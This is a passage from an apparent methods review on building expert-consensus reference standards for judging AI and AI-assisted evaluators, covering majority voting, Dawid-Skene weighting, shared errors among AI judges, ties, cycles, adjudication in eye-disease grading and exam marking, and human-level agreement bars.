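If specialists judge independently and each picks the better report in 80% of pairs, a majority of three picks it in 89.6% of pairs, a majority of five in 94.2%, and a majority of nine in 98.0%. A majority improves on a single expert only if the experts do better than guessing. If each were right 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right only 35% of the time.

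The improvement comes entirely from the pairs on which all three specialists agree. They are unanimous on 52% of pairs and right on 98.5% of those. When they split two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single specialist, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one. The experts who judged research reports for Lv and colleagues split on 42% of pairs, so a large part of that reference standard may be no more accurate than one expert's opinion.

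A panel of three raises a perfect judge's maximum score from 80% to 89.6%. It also makes differences between methods easier to detect. In the earlier example, two methods of assistance made non-experts 85% and 75% accurate, and researchers needed about 460 pairs per method to tell them apart with one expert. With a panel of three, they would need only about 235 pairs per method, but 705 expert verdicts instead of 460. If experts' time is the main constraint, it may be better to use more pairs with one verdict each, and collect a second verdict on some of them to measure agreement.

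For scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a panel's average:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one expert's scores and k is the number of experts. Averaging preserves the differences between works and divides the variance of independent errors by k. Bornmann and colleagues found a mean reliability of 0.34 for journal reviewers. At that level, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.61, and it takes eight reviewers to reach 0.8 and eighteen to reach 0.9.

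### Weighting experts without an answer key

A majority vote gives a careless expert the same weight as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. Their motivating case was patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different answers. The method can start from provisional answers, such as the majority's. It estimates how often each expert departs from those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the experts who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

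Experts' accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree, because accurate experts agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose experts A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If their mistakes are independent, the only accuracies above 50% that fit these figures are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. When B and C both vote against A, A still has a 60% chance of being right.

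The full method also allows for experts who err mostly in one direction. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example that can be put in terms of reports. Suppose a fifth of all reports contain a serious error. One reviewer flags 75% of the flawed reports but also 40% of the sound ones. A colleague flags 65% and 30%, and a more careful reviewer flags 90% and 20%. The two weaker reviewers flag a report and the careful one doesn't. The two possibilities then have these weights:

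flawed: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

sound: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability that the report is flawed is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though the majority flagged it.

The method depends on strong assumptions. The main one, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that the experts' verdicts are independent once the correct answer is fixed. The method also assumes that the correct answer is one of a few categories. *AGORA* (2026), a study of ways to pool AI judges, points out that this model is wrong when quality varies continuously, as the quality of reports presumably does.

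Rival schools of thought cause a different problem. In the earlier example with two schools of specialists, Dawid and Skene's method would always count the larger school as right and the smaller one as wrong, because it cannot represent two defensible standards.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

Suppose every expert picks the worse report in the same 10 of 100 pairs, perhaps because it cites an impressive source that doesn't support its claims. On the other 90 pairs, each expert errs independently 11.1% of the time. That adds 10 mistakes on average, so each expert is right on about 80 pairs.

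Two experts agree on all 10 of the misleading pairs and on about 72 of the others, so they agree 82% of the time. If researchers assumed that mistakes were independent, they would infer that each expert is right 90% of the time and a majority of three 97%. In fact, each expert is right 80% of the time and a majority of three 87%.

| Number of experts | Majority's accuracy, all mistakes independent | Majority's accuracy, all misled on the same 10% of pairs |
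|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90% |

No panel of these experts, however large, can exceed 90% accuracy. Asking the same experts again wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would repeat about 82% of her own verdicts and agree with a colleague at the same rate, just as she would if the experts' mistakes were independent. Unanimity is also a poor safeguard, since nine of these experts would be unanimous on about 41 pairs and wrong on 10 of them.

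*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine AI judges from seven developers. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority vote of 100 people. If the judges had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, given their individual error rates and the difficulty of the items. The actual majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

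Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%. Choosing judges from different developers would not have helped much, since the errors of such judges had a correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same developer.

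Some of these shared errors may only be disagreements with a narrow majority. On a sentence pair that divided the 100 people almost evenly, nine judges who chose the second most popular answer would all count as wrong. Kohli acknowledges that the majority label may be a mere preference in such cases, but the judges' errors were also correlated on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison favours the people because the answer key was their own majority, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct. They also weren't specialists judging open-ended work. Experts who trained together might share more errors than these annotators did, but measuring that would require an answer key that doesn't come from the experts.

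### Comparing two works or scoring each one

Asking a panel to choose between two responses, instead of rating each one, removes the effect of differences in strictness, such as those among the psychiatrists who rated AI responses for Jafari and colleagues.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities and also compared pairs of the paintings. The researchers turned each expert's answers into rankings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. These values correspond to average rank correlations between two experts of roughly 0.74 and 0.62.

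A likely explanation for the gap is that five possible scores leave many of the 50 paintings in a genre tied, while each expert compared every painting with about 24 others. Differences in how strictly the experts score can't explain it, because W depends only on the order in which each expert ranks the paintings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave 3,750 scores, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgments. The format itself therefore seems to help, at least for paintings.

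AI judges can show a similar difference. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate that a reliability of 0.8 would require about seven judgments of each text with separate scores and 1.6 with comparisons.

But a comparison doesn't show whether either work is adequate. A retailer who learns that a specialist prefers the first report on Japan still doesn't know whether to rely on it. An assisted judge could score 100% on pairs of reports that no client should use. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by combining scores and comparisons. They used paintings on which the experts' scores agreed closely to fix points on the five-point scale, and ordered the other paintings by comparison.

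A choice alone also doesn't show the reason for it, as with the two biologists who preferred the same answer about X and Y chromosomes. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, found that pairwise comparison amplifies subtle and often unimportant differences, such as tone or style. Two reports with equally sound analysis may look quite different side by side if one has a livelier introduction.

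### Ties

Experts who have to pick the better of two works will pick one even when they consider them equally good. On these pairs, even a perfect judge will match an expert only about half the time. A larger panel does not help, because its majority on a tied pair is still arbitrary.

But a forced choice can reveal a small difference that scores miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but called only 3.9% ties when it compared the answers directly. Where the scores were tied but one answer was better, the judge picked the better answer 78.5% of the time in direct comparison. Most of those ties came from coarse scoring.

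If experts may declare a draw, researchers have to decide what a draw means. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets of chatbot comparisons in which users declared a draw 30% to 40% of the time. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally capable and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings generally made the ratings slightly better at predicting later results, including draws.

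Ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They were almost equally likely whether the two chatbots' ratings were close or far apart. A tie may therefore mean that the question was too easy to separate the answers, which is useful to know about that pair but is weak evidence about the chatbots in general. The users weren't experts, and a language model rated the questions' difficulty, so the pattern might be different for professional work.

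Some studies discard ties, including *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which describes the result as a best case because decisive verdicts give the most information about which system people prefer. Discarding ties from a reference standard also removes pairs on which a good judge should recognise that neither work is better.

### Cycles

Pooled comparisons can contradict one another even if every expert is consistent. Suppose three specialists rank three reports as follows:

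| Specialist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographer | A | B | C |
| Economist | B | C | A |
| Retail analyst | C | A | B |

Two of the three experts prefer report A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. There is a majority preference in every pair, but no report beats both of the others. This is Condorcet's paradox. Researchers can still score an assisted judge on separate pairs, but they can't say which report she should have recommended.

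One judge can also produce a cycle. *ELSPR* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The works may be too similar for the judge to tell apart reliably, or the judge may prefer whichever work wins on two of three criteria, which can create a cycle in the same way as the three specialists' votes. A judge who compared every pair among three works and chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested AI judges on long answers, the rate of cycles ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

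*TASTE* (2026) examined cycles in professional designers' preferences between AI-made graphic designs. Random rankings would have produced a cycle in about 21% of the 80 cases for each criterion. The observed rate was at or below that level on all nine criteria and clearly below it on four. The study concludes that the designers shared a weak common ranking and were not divided into factions.

The low rates are good evidence against random choice on those four criteria, but they can't rule out factions. If 80% of designers rank three designs A, B, C and the other 20% rank them C, B, A, the larger group wins every comparison and no cycle appears. To detect factions, researchers would have to check whether the same designers agree with one another across comparisons.

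### One verdict or the full spread

A majority vote records a 3–2 split and a 5–0 result as the same verdict. Researchers can instead score a judge by the share of experts who made the same choice. If three of five experts prefer the first report, a judge who picks it earns 0.6 and a judge who picks the second earns 0.4. Under a majority vote, they would earn 1 and 0.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the full spread of ratings can mislead if each rater had to give one answer. A rater may consider more than one rating reasonable, for instance because the instructions don't define "toxic" precisely. If she has to pick one, the data don't show that she would also have accepted another.

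Suppose 60% of experts choose the first report and 40% choose the second. This split could arise if every expert rejects the report she didn't choose. It could also arise if 20% accept only the first report, while the other 80% accept both and split evenly between them. The second report is acceptable to 40% of experts in the first case and 80% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless raters have instructions for what to do when several answers seem right.

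The researchers tested how forcing people to choose a single rating affects which AI judge is selected, using eight judges and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For each task, they compared the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices with the judge whose decisions best matched people's when all acceptable ratings counted. On one toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on agreement with forced choices, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh.

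The 30% figure depends on an assumption about which other ratings the human raters would have accepted. The datasets contained only their forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the other acceptable ratings, using a range based on how the AI judges behaved. The experiment shows that the ranking of AI judges can change a great deal, but not how much it would change with real experts.

When researchers had only forced choices, they selected better judges with a measure that compared the full distribution of human and AI answers than with measures based on the majority. This measure did almost as well as their preferred method as long as no more than about 20% to 30% of the people who gave a negative rating would also have accepted a positive one. Beyond that, researchers needed to ask people which ratings they found acceptable, but asking about 100 items worked nearly as well as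 asking about all of them.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "Maybe" to yes-or-no questions and a "Tie" to comparisons, or asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable. This suits the two reports on Japan, where a specialist may prefer one but accept either. It is less suitable when experts disagree because some were careless. If two of five engineers overlook a bug that deletes customers' data, giving partial credit for missing it makes no sense, and the majority's verdict is the better reference. Researchers often learn why experts disagreed only after collecting their verdicts, so they should publish every verdict along with any majority they calculate.

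### A consensus reference in current use

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses expert consensus as the reference for testing how AI models report the news. Senior practitioners first explained how they judged AI answers, and the researchers turned these explanations into written standards. Two other experts then independently applied the standards to each item. A senior expert settled their disagreements, except those that reflected what the researchers call "reasonable pluralism", which a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary.

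The two experts agreed well on new items. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited, 0.69 for whether a state controlled the source, and 0.72 for whether the answer was politically neutral. It was 0.65 for the direction of any political lean, just below the researchers' threshold of 0.67. An AI judge built to apply the standards reached an F1 of 0.86 on neutrality against the experts' final labels.

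An alpha of 0.72 implies that the two experts disagreed about neutrality on roughly one answer in eight. Only those answers got a third opinion, so any mistake that both experts made became part of the reference.

The written standards also account for some of the agreement. Under one of them, for example, an AI model is neutral if it argues one side of an issue at the user's request, and fails to be neutral if it refuses. Experts who follow this rule will agree on such cases whatever they think of it. Experts who believed that the model should also mention the other side might agree just as closely on the opposite verdict. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are possible.

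The researchers' comparison of the guided judge with AI models that had no expert guidance also partly measures whether those models shared the experts' standards. Two coding agents wrote their own criteria for judging sources, and their kappa with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the guided judge. The researchers attribute the gap to expert reasoning that the agents lacked. But the agents never saw the experts' labels, and the experts counted all commercial content as bad, which an agent might reasonably have treated differently.

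Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that consensus is not objective truth, that an equally qualified panel might have produced different labels, and that a single label hides ambiguity. They plan to mark contested cases and to try panels with different members. A new panel will be most informative if it also writes its own standards, because experts who apply the existing standards can only show that those standards are clear.

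## Consensus reached by discussion or a senior expert

Experts who only vote cannot learn from one another. Suppose one of three specialists notices that a report on Japan's elderly consumers counts the same spending twice. The other two miss the mistake, prefer that report and outvote her. If the three talk first, she can show the others the mistake, and they will probably change their minds. But if she is the most senior, they might also defer to her when she is wrong, and the verdict would look just as unanimous.

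### How the main procedures work

Before a discussion, each expert usually judges every piece of work alone and records a verdict, ideally with reasons. The researchers then pick out the cases where the experts disagree, and the experts discuss those until they all accept one verdict. Cases they agreed on from the start usually aren't reviewed again, so a mistake that all of them made goes uncorrected.

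The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, replaces a meeting with anonymous rounds. The experts send their verdicts and reasons to a coordinator, who returns a summary without names, and each expert may then revise her verdict. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing or reach a level of agreement that the coordinator fixed in advance. Experts can't tell which arguments came from senior colleagues, but some pressure to conform remains because they can see which verdict has the most support.

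Bringing in a third expert only when the first two disagree, as *AgenticFinBench* did for answers to finance questions, is cheaper than having three experts judge everything. If the first two agree on 68 of 100 pairs, the researchers need 232 verdicts instead of 300. When there are two options and the third expert doesn't see the earlier verdicts, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. A third expert who reads the first two experts' reasons can weigh their arguments, but her verdict is no longer independent of theirs.

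Exam boards in England rely on senior examiners to set the standard for marking. Before marking starts, these examiners choose some students' answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each, according to the official guide *How GCSE and A Level marking works*. The boards then mix these answers, unlabelled, into the work other examiners mark. Examiners whose marks differ too much from the definitive ones may need retraining or have to stop marking.

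### How discussion changed the grading of eye disease

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest older evidence that adjudication changes a reference standard. Three retina specialists separately graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then reviewed every image they disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus.

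The consensus grade differed from the specialists' own majority grade on 113 of 1,813 images, and it was more severe in 97 of those cases. The grade changed on only 6% of images overall, but on 31% (104) of the 335 in which the specialists eventually found disease. In 80 of these 104, the majority had seen no disease. The majority also missed 11.9% of the cases that the consensus rated as moderate or worse.

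Calling these cases "missed" assumes that the consensus was right. The same three people produced both sets of grades, and the study did not check them against another kind of eye scan. Still, the causes of disagreement give some reason to trust the consensus. Three ophthalmologists who were not on the panel graded the same images, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the consensus. In 69 of these, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that a doctor can usually see once a colleague points to it. In another 39, the disagreement was over whether a spot was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens.

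The choice of reference also affected how much an improvement to an algorithm appeared to help. Krause and colleagues trained software to detect the disease and tested whether sharper images helped. They scored the software by the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For detecting any disease, however mild, sharper images raised the score by only about 1% against the majority grades, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. The gain was probably smaller against the majority grades because software that detects tiny lesions is marked wrong whenever the majority has overlooked them. An assisted judge who spots a flaw that two of three specialists miss would be marked wrong in the same way. However, the comparison may favour the consensus somewhat, because the researchers had tuned the software on other images graded by the same consensus procedure.

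### How often examiners match the definitive mark

Physics examiners usually match the definitive mark on a single question. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, lists about 2.2 million such comparisons from 2015, and the examiner's mark was identical to the definitive mark in about 95% of them. Most physics questions are fairly objective and carry six marks or fewer. Across all subjects, exact matches become rarer as questions carry more marks.

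In a 2018 update, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira estimated how often a student would receive the definitive grade, the grade that the definitive marks would produce. They combined the differences on individual questions and compared the result with the grade boundaries. The table gives the average for a single exam paper in some of the 19 subjects.

| Subject | Chance of the definitive grade on one paper |
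|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% |
| Physics | 80.5% |
| Biology | 79.2% |
| Geography | 60.2% |
| English literature | 51.0% |
| History | 50.9% |
| English language and literature | 44.6% |

Small differences in marking add up over a whole paper, which is why physics has a lower figure for grades than for single questions. Students are more likely to receive the definitive grade when a qualification combines several papers, because generous and harsh marks partly cancel out. The probability then ranges from 96% in mathematics to 52% in English language and literature, and nearly all students receive either the definitive grade or the one next to it. The spacing of grade boundaries also contributes to the gap between subjects, since a difference of a few marks changes more grades when the boundaries are close together.

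An examiner who departs from the definitive mark may be right. Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers could legitimately receive more than one mark, but the exam boards record only one. Rhead and colleagues also accept that the definitive mark may be wrong when most examiners choose a different one.

Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, used 724 exam papers to compare how well senior examiners' definitive marks and junior examiners' average marks predicted the same students' results in other exams. The average correlation with those results was 0.761 for the definitive marks and 0.778 for the junior examiners' averages. The gap was 0.005 in science and mathematics but 0.027 in the group that included the humanities. A senior examiner's mark predicted those results better than one junior examiner's mark and slightly better than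 the average of two, but the average of three or more tended to be a better predictor.

This suggests that combining several ordinary judges' opinions can produce a better reference than deferring to the best single judge. But the evidence is indirect. Junior examiners may respond more to signs of general ability, such as fluent prose, which would help their marks predict results in other subjects without making the marks fairer. Benton calls this kind of explanation fanciful, but the data don't rule it out.

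### What discussion can and cannot repair

Whether discussion improves a verdict depends on why the experts disagreed. In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues (2018) asked groups of experienced examiners why they had given different marks to the same answers. They then assigned each answer to one or more of four categories that Black and Newton had proposed two years earlier.

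| Cause of disagreement | What happens | Biology (64 answers) | English language (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | An examiner doesn't follow the marking rules | 21 | 15 |
| Attentional error | An examiner misreads or overlooks something | 23 | 2 |
| Inferential uncertainty | The answer doesn't show clearly what the student meant | 51 | 35 |
| Definitional uncertainty | The marking rules don't settle what counts as good | 15 | 48 |

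The researchers deliberately chose answers that were hard to mark, so these counts do not show how common each cause is in ordinary marking.

Discussion works well for correcting errors. One biology student wrote that the blood constricts, when it is the blood vessels that constrict. An examiner scanning for the keyword might give a mark for this, but would probably withdraw it if a colleague read the sentence aloud. Discussion also helps when one engineer shows another a line of code that deletes customers' data, or when an analyst supplies a fact that her colleague didn't know.

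Disagreements about unclear answers are harder to settle. Another biology student seems to have left out the word "than", which reversed the meaning of a sentence about diabetes. The examiners could agree to give the student the benefit of the doubt, but nothing in the answer would show that they were right.

When the standard is unclear, any agreement that experts reach through discussion is a convention. In an English exam, one student claimed that £500 could provide a small city with clean water, and the examiners did not know whether to mark the writing down for an implausible claim. They could agree on a rule for such cases, but another group could reasonably choose the opposite rule.

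The retina specialists faced a similar choice in how to identify macular oedema, a swelling near the centre of the retina. They used fatty deposits in the area as a sign of it, but some counted only deposits within one disc diameter (the width of the optic disc) of the centre, while others looked further out. The panel settled on one disc diameter for the test images, but the limit was two for the researchers' other set of adjudicated images. Although experts reached a consensus on both sets, the same eye could count as needing a referral in one and not in the other.

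It can also be hard to tell an error from a difference in standards. Morin and colleagues counted a mark as a procedural error if the principal examiner and others judged it to be outside the acceptable range. In subjects like English, where the rules leave a lot open, whether a marker has made a mistake then depends partly on the senior examiner's opinion.

### Deference to the senior or confident member

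Many people object to discussion because the most senior or confident person may simply win. Morin and colleagues saw signs of this in their meetings. In biology, the principal examiner listened to the others, and the group argued about whether the science was correct. In English, the principal examiner had the final say, and the other senior examiners were often reluctant to reveal their own marks unless these were close to the principal's. These are observations from seven meetings rather than measurements, but they are worrying because deference was strongest in the subject with the least definite standard.

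An earlier verdict can influence a second expert even if the two never meet. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) describes a 1979 experiment in which senior examiners re-marked exam papers. Their marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 when they could see the original marks and comments, and by 5.51 when they could not. Some of the closer agreement may have been justified, since a comment can draw attention to something the second examiner would have missed.

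Defenders of discussion reply that independent first verdicts and written reasons limit deference. An expert who has already given a verdict has to explain why she changed it. Anyone can check her reason if she writes that a colleague showed her a calculation error on page 12, but if she writes only that she was persuaded, the researchers have reason to suspect deference. The researchers can also ask each expert for a private verdict after the discussion, so that she can still disagree without confronting anyone.

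This reply is convincing, but records of who changed their minds can be ambiguous. One of the three retina specialists had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the final consensus, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the other two. That specialist may have seen more in the images, or the others may have found that specialist hard to contradict. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by including cases with known answers and checking whether the group followed the same person when that person was wrong.

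In Ofqual's own experiment, 32 senior examiners re-marked papers from three exams by several methods. In one method, two examiners independently marked the same paper without seeing the original mark, then discussed the questions on which they differed. Their joint mark came within two marks of the estimated true score in 86% of cases, compared with 74% for the original marks, and no other method did as well.

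However, the estimated true score was the average of the examiners' independent marks, including those of the two who later conferred. Averaging two examiners' marks without discussion would also have come closer to that score than one examiner's mark alone. Because Ofqual did not test simple averaging, the result supports using two examiners more clearly than it supports having them confer.

### Whether a second panel would agree

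Two panels of equally qualified experts who separately follow a good procedure should reach the same consensus. Unanimity within one panel is not evidence that a second would agree with it, because the procedure requires the panel's members to agree.

How often panels agree can show what the discussion achieved. Suppose again that each specialist picks the better report in 80% of pairs, that their mistakes are independent, and that two panels of three judge the same pairs.

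| How each panel reaches its verdict | Accuracy of one panel | Agreement between two panels |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows one member | 80% | 68% |
| The members vote without discussion | 89.6% | 81% |
| Discussion corrects half the mistakes that a vote would leave | 94.8% | 90% |

Researchers with only one panel couldn't tell these cases apart, because each panel would deliver a single verdict on every pair. If two panels agreed on 68% of pairs, that would suggest the discussion had wasted two of the three opinions. The researchers could conclude that discussion had made the reference more repeatable than a vote only if agreement exceeded 81%.

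The duplicate committees at NeurIPS come close to this test, since their reviewers discussed each paper before an area chair recommended a decision, yet one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In a looser comparison from exam marking, Benton estimates that the definitive mark and the average of the junior examiners' marks would typically differ by about 3.3 marks on an 80-mark paper with four equal questions, even though both are good sources of marks.

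Researchers could run the test on a sample of about 100 pairs instead of repeating the whole study. The second panel should not see the first panel's verdicts or notes. Krause and colleagues list comparing adjudication groups as one of the next steps for their field.

If two panels disagree, their written reasons may show whether one missed something or they applied different standards. Panels that agree can still share a mistake or a preference. A panel from another country or profession would be a stronger test, although disagreement with it would be harder to interpret.

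### A blind choice between human and AI interpretations

Researchers can also look for shared errors by asking an outside expert to choose between the group's interpretation and another one, without telling the expert where either came from. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agreement Is Not Quality* with 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. Three trained people and five AI models separately coded what each message was about, using 72 codes such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". A message could have several codes or none. The human coders had first practised together for three rounds and written down how to handle borderline cases.

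By the usual standard, which treats human codes as the reference, the AI models did worse than people. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of codes that both coders gave a message by the number that at least one of them gave it. The average was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model.

An education researcher with a doctorate and teaching experience, who had taken no part in the coding, then compared 855 pairs of code sets. In 555 of them, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert could prefer either set or judge both or neither adequate. In the 515 human–AI pairs with a clear preference, the expert chose the human set 265 times (51.5%) and the AI set 250 times (48.5%). Results varied widely by model, with the expert preferring Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of its pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37%.

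The results also varied by code. Liu and colleagues list 12 codes on which people and models seldom agreed and the expert favoured the AI. They also list 15 that they think still need human coders. For example, when only the AI had applied "Inquiry and Deep Questions", the expert agreed 65% of the time, compared with 23% when only a person had applied it. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which covers support for students at different levels, the figures were 27% for the AI and 86% for people.

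On some codes, the expert preferred the AI's reading even though the human coders agreed with one another fairly well. The human coders had an overlap of 0.48 on "ELA Skills Development", which covers reading and writing skills. The expert endorsed this code 61% of the time when only the AI had applied it and 30% of the time when only a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared a habit of applying such codes too sparingly. The coders' practice sessions may have encouraged this habit, since people who settle borderline cases together tend to make the same omissions.

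The list of 12 codes is much less certain than the overall result. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases. If the expert had no real preference, a code's endorsement rate over 18 cases could easily fall anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The expert also chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could gain or lose support because of the others in its set.

Relying on one expert is a more serious limit, because her preferences might reflect her own standard. The three models that did best against the human coders also applied more codes, between 1.64 and 2.10 per message compared with 1.52 for people. An expert who likes thorough coding would favour them over the human sets, though one who dislikes speculative codes might not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different expert might have sided with the human coders, and present their result as proof that agreement and quality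 can diverge, not that the human coders were wrong. If a second blind expert judged the same 855 pairs, the results would show on how many of the 12 codes she also preferred the AI.

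## Expert agreement as the bar for AI and AI-assisted judges

Researchers often call an AI judge human-level if it agrees with experts at least as often as the experts agree with one another. This bar is convenient because researchers can apply it without knowing the correct verdicts. But a judge can meet it partly by sharing the experts' mistakes, and a judge that is more accurate than the experts can fall short of it.

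*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early example. Experts compared chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 compared the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The paper concludes that strong AI judges reach "the same level of agreement between humans".

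Both figures leave out ties, which probably helped GPT-4. The researchers showed it each pair twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. The 85% therefore excludes the pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself, but the experts' verdicts were not filtered this way. *Rating Roulette* rescored MT-Bench using alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. GPT-4's alpha with people was 0.40, lower than the 0.48 between people, and the best of the four AI judges reached 0.43.

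### Physicians as the bar for medical graders

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether an AI's answer to a health question meets each criterion. OpenAI compared this grader with physicians by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the grader scored 0.709. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation.

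One overall score is hard to compare with a range across themes. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, made a more direct comparison. It scored each physician against the others who judged the same case, and a newer AI grader, Gemma-4-31B, against the same physicians' verdicts. The physicians scored 0.672 and the grader scored 0.698 (95% confidence interval 0.692 to 0.705).

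Some graders fall short of expert agreement on some sets of cases. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, examined 52 cases that also appear in the original HealthBench comparison. AI graders scored about 0.67 on these cases, while the physicians scored 0.728.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 mostly reflects the physicians' disagreement, which limits how high any grader can score, but that limit may be well above 0.709. Nearly every case had exactly two verdicts, so a grader would match one physician on the 22.5% of cases where they disagreed and could match both on the rest. Since physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, the highest possible macro F1 is about 0.86. The practical limit will be lower if physicians were about equally likely to give either verdict on many cases, because no grader can predict those verdicts. But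 the disagreement rate alone doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was close to the practical limit.

### What a five-point gap can hide

Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval's AI grader as "only 5% below" the experts. It agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. If every comparison were a two-way choice and all mistakes were independent, these figures would imply the following accuracies:

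expert's accuracy = (1 + √(2 × 0.708 − 1)) / 2 = 0.822

grader's accuracy = (0.657 − 0.178) / (2 × 0.822 − 1) = 0.744

| Judge | Agreement with an expert | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader | 65.7% | 74% |
| Another expert | 70.8% | 82% |
| Perfect judge | 82% | 100% |

The five-point gap in agreement corresponds to a gap of about eight points in accuracy. The grader would be wrong on about 26 comparisons in 100, and an expert on about 18. A grader as accurate as the experts would still be wrong on about 18, and getting those right could raise its score by another 11 points.

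These accuracies are approximate because GDPval allowed ties. They also depend on why the experts disagreed. If instead about 42% of the comparisons had an obvious winner, which experts always found, and the rest were toss-ups, the experts would still agree 70.8% of the time. But the grader's 65.7% would then mean that it found the obvious winner only 88% of the time, 12 points less than the experts.

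An average gap can also hide a bias. The grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues relate this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. If the grader does this, its mistakes would not cancel out when comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not judge them reliably, for reasons such as its lack of internet access. They still recommend expert graders.

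A judge who is better than the experts can also fall below the bar. In the earlier example of shared errors, every expert misjudged the same 10 of 100 pairs. Each expert was right on about 80 pairs and agreed with a colleague on about 82. Suppose a judge gets those 10 pairs right and makes mistakes on the other 90 as often as an expert does. She is right on 90 pairs but matches an expert on only 72, so she appears to be 10 points below human level.

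### Scoring a judge against an average

Many comparisons set the human bar too low because they score the experts against each other but score the AI against the experts' average, which is easier to match.

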